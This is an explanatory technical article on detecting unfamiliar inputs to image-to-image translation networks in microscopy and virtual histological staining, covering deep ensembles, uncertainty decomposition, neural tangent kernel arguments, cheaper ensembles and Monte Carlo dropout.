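# Out-of-distribution detection through predictive uncertainty in image-to-image translation models

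## Image translation models and unfamiliar inputs

Image-to-image translation predicts one kind of image from another kind of image of the same scene or sample. A neural network can turn a street map into an aerial photograph, or a microscope image of unstained cells into an image of how they would look with a fluorescent dye. Biologists and pathologists are interested in such predictions because real staining takes time and uses up reagents and often tissue. However, the network produces an output for any image it receives, even one quite unlike its training data, and that output may look perfectly good. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying such unfamiliar inputs. One approach uses predictive uncertainty, a numerical estimate of how wrong the output might be. Researchers often estimate it by running several separately trained models (an ensemble) on the same image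 and measuring how much their outputs differ.

### Two translation tasks

Living cells are nearly transparent. Phase-contrast microscopy makes them visible without dye by converting small delays in the light passing through them into differences in brightness, but it does not show which proteins a cell carries. To see those, laboratories fix the cells chemically, attach fluorescent antibodies and take another image. *Trustworthy in silico cell labeling via ensemble-based image translation* (Imboden, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained to predict the fluorescence image from the phase-contrast one. The input shows mesenchymal stromal cells from human bone marrow. The output is a grayscale image of the same field, in which bright pixels indicate a marker such as CD105, a protein on the cells' surface.

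The other task is predicting one tissue stain from another, a form of virtual staining. Pathologists usually start with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine stain, which shows the overall architecture of a tissue slice. Special stains pick out one component. Sirius Red binds collagen, the protein that builds up as a liver scars, so the share of tissue it colors measures how far the scarring has gone. In *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining*, Siddiqui, Friebel and colleagues (2026) compared six network designs that predict the Sirius Red image of mouse liver from the H&E image. They cut each scanned slide into small square tiles, shrank every tile to 256 by 256 pixels, translated the tiles one at a time and reassembled the results into a virtual slide.

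### Training with matched pairs

For the cells, matched pairs are easy to come by, because the same field can go under the microscope in both modes. Training is then ordinary regression. With phase-contrast images $x_i$, fluorescence images $y_i$ and a network $f$ with weights $w$, Imboden and colleagues look for the weights that minimize the average discrepancy over the $n$ training pairs:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;w),\,y_i\big)$$

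The loss $\ell$ compares the predicted image with the true one. A common choice is the L1 loss, the absolute difference in brightness at each pixel.

Their network is a U-Net. Its early layers shrink the image to a small, coarse representation, and its late layers expand it back to full size. Skip connections copy the output of each early layer to the matching late layer. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) chose the same design for pix2pix, the system they introduced in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, because input and output share much low-level detail, such as the position of edges, which would otherwise have to pass through the small middle layers.

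A pixel loss on its own tends to blur. Where several sharp outputs would all fit the same input, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is a compromise between them, and a compromise between sharp pictures is a smeared one. Pix2pix counters this with a second network, the discriminator, which receives an input together with an output and classifies the output as real or generated. Training pushes the translating network, the generator $G$, towards outputs that the discriminator $D$ misclassifies, while the pixel loss keeps them near the true target:

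$$G^*=\arg\min_G\max_D\;\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cGAN}}(G,D)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{L1}(G)$$

This arrangement is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), and $\lambda$ is the weight of the pixel loss, which Isola and colleagues set to 100. To measure the gain from the adversarial loss, they generated street images from maps of labeled regions and ran a standard recognition network on the results. The network labeled 42% of pixels correctly in images from a model trained with the pixel loss alone, 66% in images from a model trained with both losses, and 80% in real photographs.

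A trained pix2pix model produces nearly the same output every time for a given input, even when several outputs would be plausible, and this matters a good deal for uncertainty. Isola and colleagues tried feeding random noise to the generator to vary its outputs, but the generator learned to ignore the noise. They then switched off units in the network at random, even at test time, and still saw only minor variation.

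### Training without pairs

Matching images is harder with tissue because a laboratory normally puts each stain on its own slice, and slices differ and deform. *UNIStainNet* (2026) reports that H&E and antibody stains on neighboring slices are misaligned by 10 to 50 pixels, enough to make pixel losses unreliable. The two slices from each mouse liver were not even neighbors, so Siddiqui and colleagues trained on unpaired collections of about 201,000 H&E tiles and 196,000 Sirius Red tiles.

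The standard method for this situation is CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced. It trains two generators at once, $G$ from domain $X$ (say H&E) to domain $Y$ (Sirius Red) and $F$ back from $Y$ to $X$, each with its own discriminator. The adversarial loss makes $G(x)$ resemble a member of $Y$. That is a weak demand, since infinitely many mappings would produce a convincing set of Sirius Red tiles, including ones that pair each H&E tile with the stain of some quite different piece of liver. Zhu and colleagues add the requirement that a round trip should restore the original image:

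$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cyc}}(G,F)=\mathbb E_{x}\big[\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1\big]+\mathbb E_{y}\big[\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1\big]$$

This is the cycle-consistency loss. The full objective adds it, with a weight of 10, to the two adversarial losses.

Cycle consistency rules out some mappings but can still leave more than one. If $G$ makes a systematic swap and $F$ undoes it, the original image is recovered perfectly even though the translation is wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that a model that turned street photographs into label maps sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, and that one that turned Monet's paintings into photographs often rendered daytime scenes as sunsets. A virtual staining model trained the same way could in principle put collagen in the wrong tissue without being penalized. Paired training prevents this kind of error, at least on inputs like the training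 data.

Diffusion models turn noise into an image in many small steps guided by the input, rather than in a single pass through a generator. CycleDiffusion, the one diffusion method in the liver comparison, encodes an H&E tile into noise over 200 steps and decodes that noise into a Sirius Red tile over another 200.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An in-distribution input comes from the same source and conditions as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey by Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), defines OOD relative to the joint distribution of inputs and labels that the training pairs represent. When a translation model is in use, only the input is available, so in practice the comparison is with the distribution of training inputs. The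 boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs is vague. For example, there is no sharp line between slightly brighter lighting, which hardly counts as a new distribution, and severe overexposure, which does.

Hong and colleagues list seven factors that can shift, including the imaging technique and the patient group. For translation models, sorting the cases by what has gone wrong is more convenient.

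Imaging faults degrade the image without changing the sample. Imboden and colleagues simulated overexposure, uneven lighting and the wrong magnification by editing ordinary test images. Sensor noise is another such fault. In *Robustness via Uncertainty-aware Cycle Consistency*, Upadhyay, Chen and Akata (2021) trained translators on clean images and then added three kinds of noise at increasing levels.

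Physical artifacts are things on the slide that should not be there. In cell culture, the most common are crystals from the staining buffer, air bubbles, scratches and bacteria. They often cover a small part of the image and leave the rest usable. This is one reason to map uncertainty across the image and not just compute a single number for the whole image.

A change of staining or scanner slightly alters every pixel in an image. Hospitals follow different protocols for acquiring and processing images, so a model trained at one hospital receives shifted inputs as soon as another uses it. Siddiqui and colleagues list as a limitation that all the mouse livers in their study came from one staining laboratory.

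New cell or tissue types change the content of the image. Imboden and colleagues gave their CD105 model images of prostate cancer cells, which should not carry CD105, so the correct output would show no marker. They also tested milder changes by giving a model trained on untreated prostate cancer cells images of cells exposed to the drug enzalutamide, which alters their shape and reduces their fat droplets. They tested another model, trained on cultures covering 20% of the dish, with cultures covering 50%, 80% and 100%. Outside biology, CycleGAN's horse-to-zebra model failed on a photograph of a person riding a horse. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to the training set, which contained wild horses and zebras but no riders.

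The most obvious unfamiliar input is the wrong kind of image. In *Disentangled Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Medical Generative Models*, Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro (2022) trained a CycleGAN to convert one type of brain MRI scan (T1-weighted) into another (T2-weighted), then fed it brain CT scans and photographs of faces. In a hospital, a misrouted file could send the model a CT scan. The faces are a very easy test, because anyone who glanced at the input would notice the mistake.

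### Why the model gives no warning

An image classifier returns a probability for each class, and a low top probability is a hint, though not a reliable one, that something is wrong. Kendall and Gal (2017) point out in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that such scores do not necessarily capture the model's uncertainty. An ordinary translation network does not return even these scores, only one brightness value per pixel and color channel. A value of 120 does not indicate whether 60 would have been nearly as likely. Given an OOD image $x$, the trained network of Imboden and colleagues still computes $f(x;w)$ in the same format, but usually with worse quality.

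The user also cannot check the output against the truth, because any loss that compares a prediction with its target needs the target $y$, which virtual staining is meant to avoid producing. A laboratory can measure average accuracy beforehand on a test set with real stains, but it has no real stain to compare with the output for a particular patient's tile.

Inspecting the output helps less than one might hope. Siddiqui and colleagues showed real and generated Sirius Red tiles to three readers, two of them liver specialists. The readers recognized only 38% of the best model's tiles as generated, against 62% of the worst model's. Three readers is a small panel, but the result is what one would expect from adversarial training, which optimizes for this kind of realism. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues, 2024) defines a hallucination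 as a prediction that diverges from the true target, however real it looks. The dangerous ones fall well within the range of genuine stained tissue and can be detected only by comparison with the target.

### Two sources of uncertainty

If the network doesn't output a measure of uncertainty, one must be added, usually starting with a distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input. For example, if two stromal cells look identical under phase contrast but carry different amounts of CD105, no number of training images will let a model tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data or from a model that the data don't fully determine. The CD105 model has this kind of uncertainty when applied to prostate cancer cells, and training it on images of those cells with their true stains would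 reduce the uncertainty.

In numbers, suppose that $T$ plausible versions of a model each return, for a given pixel, a predicted value $\mu_t$ and a predicted noise variance $\sigma_t^2$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the predicted values. Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro split the total variance like this:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\;\approx\;\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu_t-\bar\mu\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

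The aleatoric term is the average noise that the versions predict, and the epistemic term is how much their predicted values $\mu$ differ. A standard U-Net or CycleGAN returns only $\mu$, so the aleatoric term requires an extra output for the noise. The epistemic term can be computed from the $\mu$ outputs of two or more models.

Kendall and Gal argued that epistemic uncertainty can identify inputs far from the training data and that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot. This claim motivates most of the work on OOD detection through predictive uncertainty. It is plausible, but later writers have found it too simple. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls it misleading as a general rule, and adds that the aleatoric uncertainty people compute is only an estimate from a model with finite data and can be badly wrong. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026)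 cites results from 2024 in which, for one common family of measures, the aleatoric ones detected OOD inputs better than the epistemic ones.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce. All the training data are fair coin flips at location 0. At location 1 the outcome always equals a hidden bit, about which the flips carry no information. By the field's standard measure, the uncertainty at location 1 is entirely epistemic, yet no number of further flips would reduce it. A single observation at location 1 would remove it. OOD inputs may often be in this position. More pictures of stromal cells need not help with prostate cancer cells; the laboratory would have to stain some prostate cancer cells. The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty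 remains a useful guide to where doubt comes from, but it does not guarantee that a measured "epistemic" value will rise when it should.

Experiments need to test three things about predictive uncertainty in image translation models. The first is whether it rises on unfamiliar inputs at all. Hong and colleagues, whose survey covers classification and segmentation, cite an argument that several popular estimators, including ensembles, fail to detect OOD inputs. The second is whether it rises enough to flag a single image. Uncertainty also varies among familiar images, so the two groups can have clearly different averages and still overlap too much for any cutoff to separate individual images. The third is whether uncertainty tracks translation error. A model may translate an unusual input quite well, and it may be, as Siddiqui and colleagues put it, "confidently wrong" on an ordinary one.

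## How disagreement within an ensemble measures uncertainty

A neural network starts from random weights and is trained on images in random order, so changing the random seed produces a somewhat different network even when the data and architecture stay the same. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used this variation to estimate uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained a group of networks from different seeds, called a deep ensemble, and combined their predictions into one distribution, which widens where the networks disagree.

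Bagging, an older way of making members differ, gives each member its own random resample of the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. A resample of the original size contains about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Random starting weights and random ordering of the training data produced enough variety on their own.

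"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" mostly tests classifiers. In one experiment, networks trained on handwritten digits were given letters. As the ensemble grew, its combined prediction spread more evenly over the ten digit classes, as it should for an image that belongs to none of them. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### From several images to one score

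A translation network returns an image instead of class probabilities, so the comparison happens pixel by pixel. Suppose a laboratory has trained $K$ generators $G_1,\dots,G_K$ from different seeds. It runs all of them on the same input $x$ and averages the outputs at each pixel $p$ and color channel $c$:

$$\bar y(x)_{c,p}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_k(x)_{c,p}$$

Siddiqui and colleagues then compute the sample variance of the $K$ values in each channel and add up the red, green and blue variances:

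$$U(x)_p=\sum_{c}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(G_k(x)_{c,p}-\bar y(x)_{c,p}\big)^2$$

The values $U(x)_p$ form the uncertainty map. Imboden and colleagues use single-channel fluorescence images and map the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

Suppose four ensemble members predict 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 for one grayscale pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The mean is 0.5, and the squared deviations from it are 0.09, 0, 0.09 and 0. Dividing their sum, 0.18, by $K-1=3$ gives a variance of 0.06 and a standard deviation of about 0.24. At another pixel, the members predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50. The mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.008, thirty times smaller. Both pixels are the same mid-gray in the mean image and differ only in the uncertainty map.

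Some formulas divide by $K$ instead of $K-1$, which would turn 0.24 into 0.21. For a fixed number of members, this multiplies every value by the same factor, so the ranking of pixels and images does not change.

To get one uncertainty score per tile, Siddiqui and colleagues average the standard deviation over the set $\mathcal T$ of pixels that show tissue:

$$\bar\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal T}\sqrt{U(x)_p}$$

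The median score for their CycleGAN ensemble was about 39 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. They divide this by three and interpret it as roughly 13 units per channel. That looks too low, because their formula adds variances across channels rather than standard deviations. If the three channels vary equally, a score of 39 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22.5 units per channel, or 9% of the full range instead of 5%.

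Both studies also use the mean image as the prediction. This is a drawback when the members are trained adversarially. If ten sharp images place a collagen fiber in ten slightly different positions, the fiber is blurred in their mean, much as it would be in the output of a network trained with a pixel loss alone.

### Where the two variance terms come from

The split of total variance into an aleatoric and an epistemic term follows from treating the ensemble as a lottery. Each member $k$ predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and a noise variance $\sigma_k^2$ for a pixel. Pick a member at random, then draw a value $y$ from that member's distribution. The expected value of $y$ is the average of the means, $\bar\mu$. For a given member, the expected value of $y^2$ is $\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2$. Since a variance is the expected square minus the square of the expectation,

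$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\frac1K\sum_k\big(\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2\big)-\bar\mu^2=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2}_{\text{mean of the variances}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k\mu_k^2-\bar\mu^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}$$

Suppose the four members above also predict noise variances of 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The aleatoric term is their average, 0.02. The epistemic term is the variance of the members' predictions, which is 0.045 when dividing by $K$. Disagreement therefore makes up about 70% of the total variance of 0.065.

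Training the extra output for $\sigma_k^2$ requires a different loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, which for one pixel is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{\big(y-\mu(x)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

A larger predicted variance reduces the penalty for errors in the second term but increases the first term, so the loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the typical squared error. Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro replace the L1 distance in CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss with this loss, so the variance output is trained on round trips. In the generator that makes T2-weighted scans, it is trained to predict the error in restoring a real T2 scan from a generated T1 scan, which may differ from the error in translating a real T1 scan.

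The cell and liver ensembles have no variance output, so their uncertainty maps contain only the variance of the means. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had criticized this shortcut. When they fitted 20 noisy points on the curve $y=x^3$, the spread of five networks trained on squared error was a worse measure of uncertainty than a variance learned with the likelihood loss. Their criticism matters most for error bars that need to include noise, but disagreement between the networks is more relevant for OOD detection.

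The sources of that disagreement also depend on how the members were trained. For the two stromal cells that look identical but differ in CD105, members trained with a pixel loss all output nearly the same compromise, so the spread is small even though the prediction is poor. An adversarial loss forces each member to produce a sharp output, and members with different seeds may produce different ones, so some of the ambiguity in the input shows up as spread. Unpaired training adds variation that the adversarial and cycle losses do not rule out. Siddiqui and colleagues interpret high spread as a sign that the training objective does not determine a unique translation. They still call this uncertainty epistemic, but more tiles of the same kind might not reduce it.

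### Why members should diverge away from the data

Training pushes all ensemble members towards the same outputs on the training images but does not directly constrain their outputs on other images. Similarly, several flexible curves fitted to the same ten points pass close together at those points and diverge beyond them. Researchers hope that image networks behave the same way.

For very wide networks this can be made exact. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from the known result that, in the limit of infinite width, a network trained on squared error ends up as the sum of two functions, $f_\infty(x)=\mu(x)+\gamma(x)$, with

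$$\mu(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y,\qquad \gamma(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and targets, and $f_0$ is the random function that the network computes before training. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how much a small training step on input $x'$ moves the output at $x$. Since $\mu$ is the same for every seed, all the disagreement comes from $\gamma$, the part of $f_0$ that training has not removed.

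With a single training input $x_1$, the second formula reduces to

$$\gamma(x)=f_0(x)-r(x)\,f_0(x_1),\qquad r(x)=\frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}$$

At $x_1$, $r=1$, so $\gamma=0$ and all members agree. At an input that training on $x_1$ does not affect, $r=0$ and each member still returns its random starting value. Between these extremes, if the starting values have variance 1 everywhere and their correlation between $x$ and $x_1$ is also $r$, the variance across members is $1-r^2$. This is 0.19 for a close input with $r=0.9$ and 0.75 for a more distant one with $r=0.5$.

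In real networks, that correlation does not equal $r$. He et al. trace the mismatch to the starting function, which lacks the variance that all layers before the last should contribute. As a result, a standard deep ensemble does not match any exact Bayesian calculation, even at infinite width. They propose adding to each member a different fixed random function that supplies the missing variance. They prove that the resulting ensemble is more conservative than a standard one in the infinite-width limit. It also performed better in some OOD tests with ordinary networks.

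In finite networks, ensemble members also disagree because their kernels differ. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, point out that random initialization determines both the initial outputs and the initial gradients, so the kernel varies from member to member. On a toy problem, the variance from the initial outputs grew with distance from the training points, while the variance from the kernel depended on the angle to them. A third component depended on both. The components that involve the kernel shrink in proportion to one over the network's width. Kobayashi and colleagues removed part of the noise by changing how the members are initialized, which improved OOD detection in some trained ensembles. The initialization, which most users leave at the software's default, therefore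 affects which inputs count as unfamiliar.

These results support using ensemble spread for image translation only by analogy, because a U-Net has finite width and a CycleGAN generator trains against a changing discriminator, without fixed targets $Y$.

### When the argument fails

Models that agree on the data are not guaranteed to disagree elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) give a counterexample in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Suppose only two hypotheses are possible, $g$ and $h$, and they differ at every input. Once a little data rules out $h$, the uncertainty falls to zero everywhere, including at inputs far from any observation.

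D'Angelo and Henning study Bayesian neural networks, which replace the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, obtained by updating a prior to fit the data. Researchers often treat a deep ensemble as a few samples from such a distribution, though they disagree about how well the ensemble approximates it. D'Angelo and Henning examine the exact distribution, so the failures they find are not due to approximation.

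They show that the result depends on how the model measures similarity between inputs. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, can use a similarity that depends only on distance:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\Big)$$

The remaining variance at a new input is then a constant minus a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. That sum behaves like an estimate of how densely the training data cover the region, so the uncertainty is high where data are sparse. Infinitely wide networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, lack this property. Their prior uncertainty varies between inputs, and their measure of similarity does not behave like a distance. D'Angelo and Henning trained an infinitely wide ReLU model to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. Its most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than its least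 uncertain photograph of clothing. In D'Angelo and Henning's low-dimensional tests, narrower networks behaved much like the infinite ones.

The prior over the weights also affects the uncertainty. For one small network, two priors fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainty outside it.

Good predictions and good detection may also conflict. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with two models, one with the distance-based similarity and one that assumed periodicity. The periodic model had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), but it was also confident far outside the training range because it assumed the pattern continued there. Something similar could happen with image networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so two ensemble members may agree on an unfamiliar kind of cell, rightly or wrongly, simply because its edges look like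 edges in the training images.

Some researchers try to specify high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs directly. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018) argues that priors on individual weights are poorly suited to this. Its method adds noise to training inputs and trains the model to be uncertain on the noisy inputs, in the hope that uncertainty near the edge of the data will carry over to everything beyond it. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) places the prior on functions and reports the best average rank for OOD detection across a set of regression problems, 1.5 against 2.9 for a standard method with priors on weights. With images, however, the method's accuracy depended heavily on which inputs the prior was applied to. D'Angelo and Henning had anticipated this difficulty, since someone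 has to specify in advance where the model should be uncertain, which comes close to training on OOD examples.

Imboden and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism behind ensemble uncertainty is "not fully understood". The theory gives good reason to expect ensemble members to disagree more on unfamiliar images, but it doesn't guarantee this for a particular U-Net or CycleGAN, so each one needs testing.

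### How many members

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members by default. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, nearly all the improvement came from the first few added networks: a single network misclassified 22.2% of images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%.

For image translation, Imboden and colleagues found six ensemble members enough for a robust map of the standard deviation. Siddiqui and colleagues used ten. They cite an earlier analysis in which calibration error and average epistemic uncertainty both leveled off near ten members. That analysis was of biomedical image segmentation, which assigns labels to pixels, so the plateau could lie elsewhere for translation.

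An ensemble of six or ten members should give a rough estimate of the standard deviation at a single pixel. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, the estimate has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(K-1)}$ for $K$ members. This is 32% for six members and 24% for ten, and reducing it to 10% would take about 50. Averaging over a whole tile reduces the error, but by less than it would if the pixels were independent, because a member that deviates at one pixel tends to deviate at its neighbors too.

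The compute required grows in proportion to $K$. Siddiqui and colleagues trained six network designs ten times each, for a total of 60 training runs, most of them 750,000 steps long. Running the ensemble also takes more compute, since one CycleDiffusion model needs 400 steps per tile and ten need 4,000.

Roccapriore, Boebinger and colleagues (2022), in *Probing electron beam induced transformations on a single defect level*, used an ensemble on a working electron microscope to turn noisy images of graphene into maps of atomic positions. They treated regions of high variance as possible signs of unfamiliar input, such as a new type of atom. Running every member on each image could be too slow for aiming the beam at particular atoms, although powerful graphics processors cut the time to a few seconds. They generally preferred to compare the members at the start of a session and then use only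 the best one. This gives up the warning signal for the rest of the session, when conditions may change.

### Cheaper ensembles

Several methods reduce the computation needed to train an ensemble. A Snapshot ensemble, for example, comes from a single training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, falls until the network settles, and the program saves a copy as a member of the ensemble. The rate then jumps back up, which moves the network away from that solution, and the cycle repeats.

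BatchEnsemble lets the members share most of their weights. Each layer has one large matrix $W$, and member $k$ has two short vectors $r_k$ and $s_k$ that rescale its entries:

$$W_k=W\circ\big(r_k s_k^{\top}\big)$$

The circle stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has about 262,000 shared weights and needs only 1,024 extra numbers per member. To use this method in a U-Net, Imboden and colleagues had to extend the published code to the layers that enlarge the image.

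Their own method, FastEnsemble, relies on the finding that paths of low loss connect the different solutions a network can reach. They train one network normally and then move along such a path to the next solution instead of starting again. Given members $w_1,\dots,w_m$, training for the next one starts at $w_m$ and minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;w),y_i\big)-\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert w-w_j\rVert_1$$

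The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second rewards distance from the existing members, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Imboden and colleagues report that each further member adds 3% to 5% to the training time, so six models take about 1.2 times as long to train as one, compared with six times as long if they are trained independently. The settings they list give a slightly higher ratio of 1.3, with 200 units of training for the first model and 12 for each of the other five.

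This objective's weakness is that it rewards distance between weights rather than outputs. Multiplying the weights going into a ReLU unit by ten and dividing the weights coming out of it by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so two members can be far apart by this measure and still agree on every image. He and colleagues also mention the proposal that deep ensembles succeed because independent starts lead to quite different solutions. If that is right, members reached by a short path from the first one should be less varied. In the detection tests of Imboden and colleagues, however, FastEnsemble performed about as well as six independent networks, and slightly better than Snapshot and BatchEnsemble. FastEnsemble reduces computation only during training, since its six U-Nets still take six passes per image.

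### Measuring disagreement with image similarity

Pixel variance counts every difference in brightness or color, whether or not it matters. MUNIT, one of the six designs in Siddiqui and colleagues' study, encodes a tile's content separately from its style. According to their analysis, MUNIT members trained from different seeds produced the same collagen content but rendered it in different styles, a difference that apparently does not matter. MUNIT had the highest median spread of the five GAN designs, although the amount of collagen hardly differed between members.

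One alternative is to compare the outputs in pairs, with whatever measure of difference $d$ suits the purpose:

$$D(x)=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}d\big(G_j(x),G_k(x)\big)$$

Different choices of $d$ give different measures of disagreement. If $d$ is the squared difference at a pixel, $D$ is exactly twice the sample variance. For example, the four values 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 have a sample variance of 0.06, and the average squared difference over their six pairs is 0.12.

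Another choice for $d$ is one minus the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. LPIPS compares two images through the internal features of a network trained to recognize objects and is less sensitive to small shifts. Siddiqui and colleagues used both measures to compare virtual stains with real ones, but measured disagreement between members by pixel variance.

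Their results give a reason for caution about such a switch. Two CycleGANs of different sizes had almost the same SSIM (0.334 and 0.342) and the same LPIPS (0.038), yet their average errors in the share of tissue occupied by collagen were 0.8 and 8.5 percentage points. SSIM and LPIPS did not reflect this difference when comparing virtual stains with real ones, so they could also miss a difference in collagen between two members' outputs. For liver scarring, it might be better to measure the collagen share in each member's output and take the standard deviation across members. That would ignore harmless differences in style, but it would give one number per tile or slide instead of a map and miss any fault that leaves the total amount of collagen unchanged.

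## Uncertainty from dropout, weight noise, predicted variance and repeated sampling

An ensemble gets different predictions from separately trained networks. A single network can produce different predictions through random changes to its units, its weights or, in a generative model, the starting noise. It can also be trained to output a variance directly. These methods usually take less training than six or ten separate networks, but not all of them measure the same thing as ensemble spread.

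### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random share $p$ of a network's units at every training step and scales up the others to keep the average signal the same. Users normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, passes the same image through the network several times, and computes the mean and variance of the outputs, as for an ensemble. Under certain conditions this approximates a Bayesian neural network, so researchers usually interpret the variance as epistemic uncertainty.

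*Uncertainty Estimation in Contrast-Enhanced MR Image Translation with Multi-Axis Fusion* (Baltruschat, Janbakhshi and colleagues, 2023) applies Monte Carlo dropout to a network that predicts a contrast-enhanced brain scan from scans taken without the contrast agent. The network had dropout at a rate of 0.1 after every convolution layer, and the uncertainty scores came from nine passes. These scores hardly correlated with the translation error, while those from a nine-member ensemble correlated moderately.

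A small calculation suggests why dropout can be a poor substitute for an ensemble. Take one output that is a weighted sum of activations $h_i$ with weights $w_i$. If dropout switches off each activation with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining ones by $1/(1-p)$, the output's variance is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2h_i^2$$

This formula does not include distance from the training data. An unfamiliar image gets a higher variance only if it happens to produce larger activations, or activations at units with larger weights. The variance also depends on $p$, which the user chooses. Deep networks are more complicated, but the same concern applies to them.

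A low dropout rate $p$ helps preserve accuracy but may weaken detection. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and restores it, on simulated fluid flows. They set the dropout rate to 0.001 to preserve accuracy. Dropout's AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores above a random familiar one, was 0.61 for a distant region of the same flow, 0.55 for a different flow and 0.65 for random numbers. An ensemble of six scored 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00 on the same tests. Ebert and colleagues attribute dropout's low scores to the low rate. This is plausible because each unit is off in one pass out of a thousand, so a few dozen passes leave most units on throughout.

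More dropout can make the images worse. Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, reconstructed chest CT scans from sparse, noisy measurements. The dropout model took 47 minutes to train, while an ensemble of ten took 441 minutes. However, the dropout model's peak signal-to-noise ratio was 30.3 decibels, compared with 35.0 for the ensemble, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error about 70% higher.

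### Noise on the weights

DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of units. A convolutional network applies each weight at every position, so switching one off changes the whole image. The procedure is otherwise the same as for dropout and has the same main weakness, which is that the user sets the noise level by hand.

Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns the noise level. Each weight gets a mean $m_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$, and every pass draws a fresh value $w_i=m_i+s_i\varepsilon_i$, with $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard normal distribution. Training maximizes

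$$\mathbb E_{q(w)}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution over weights, $p(w)$ is the prior and $\mathcal D$ is the training data. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalizes distance from the prior. Since the first term grows with the number of examples, more data usually shrinks the standard deviations of the weights that matter. The spread of predictions is therefore a more natural measure of epistemic uncertainty than it is with a fixed dropout rate. But the usual version of SVI treats the weights as independent and stays around a single solution, and Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, note that variational methods often underestimate uncertainty in practice.

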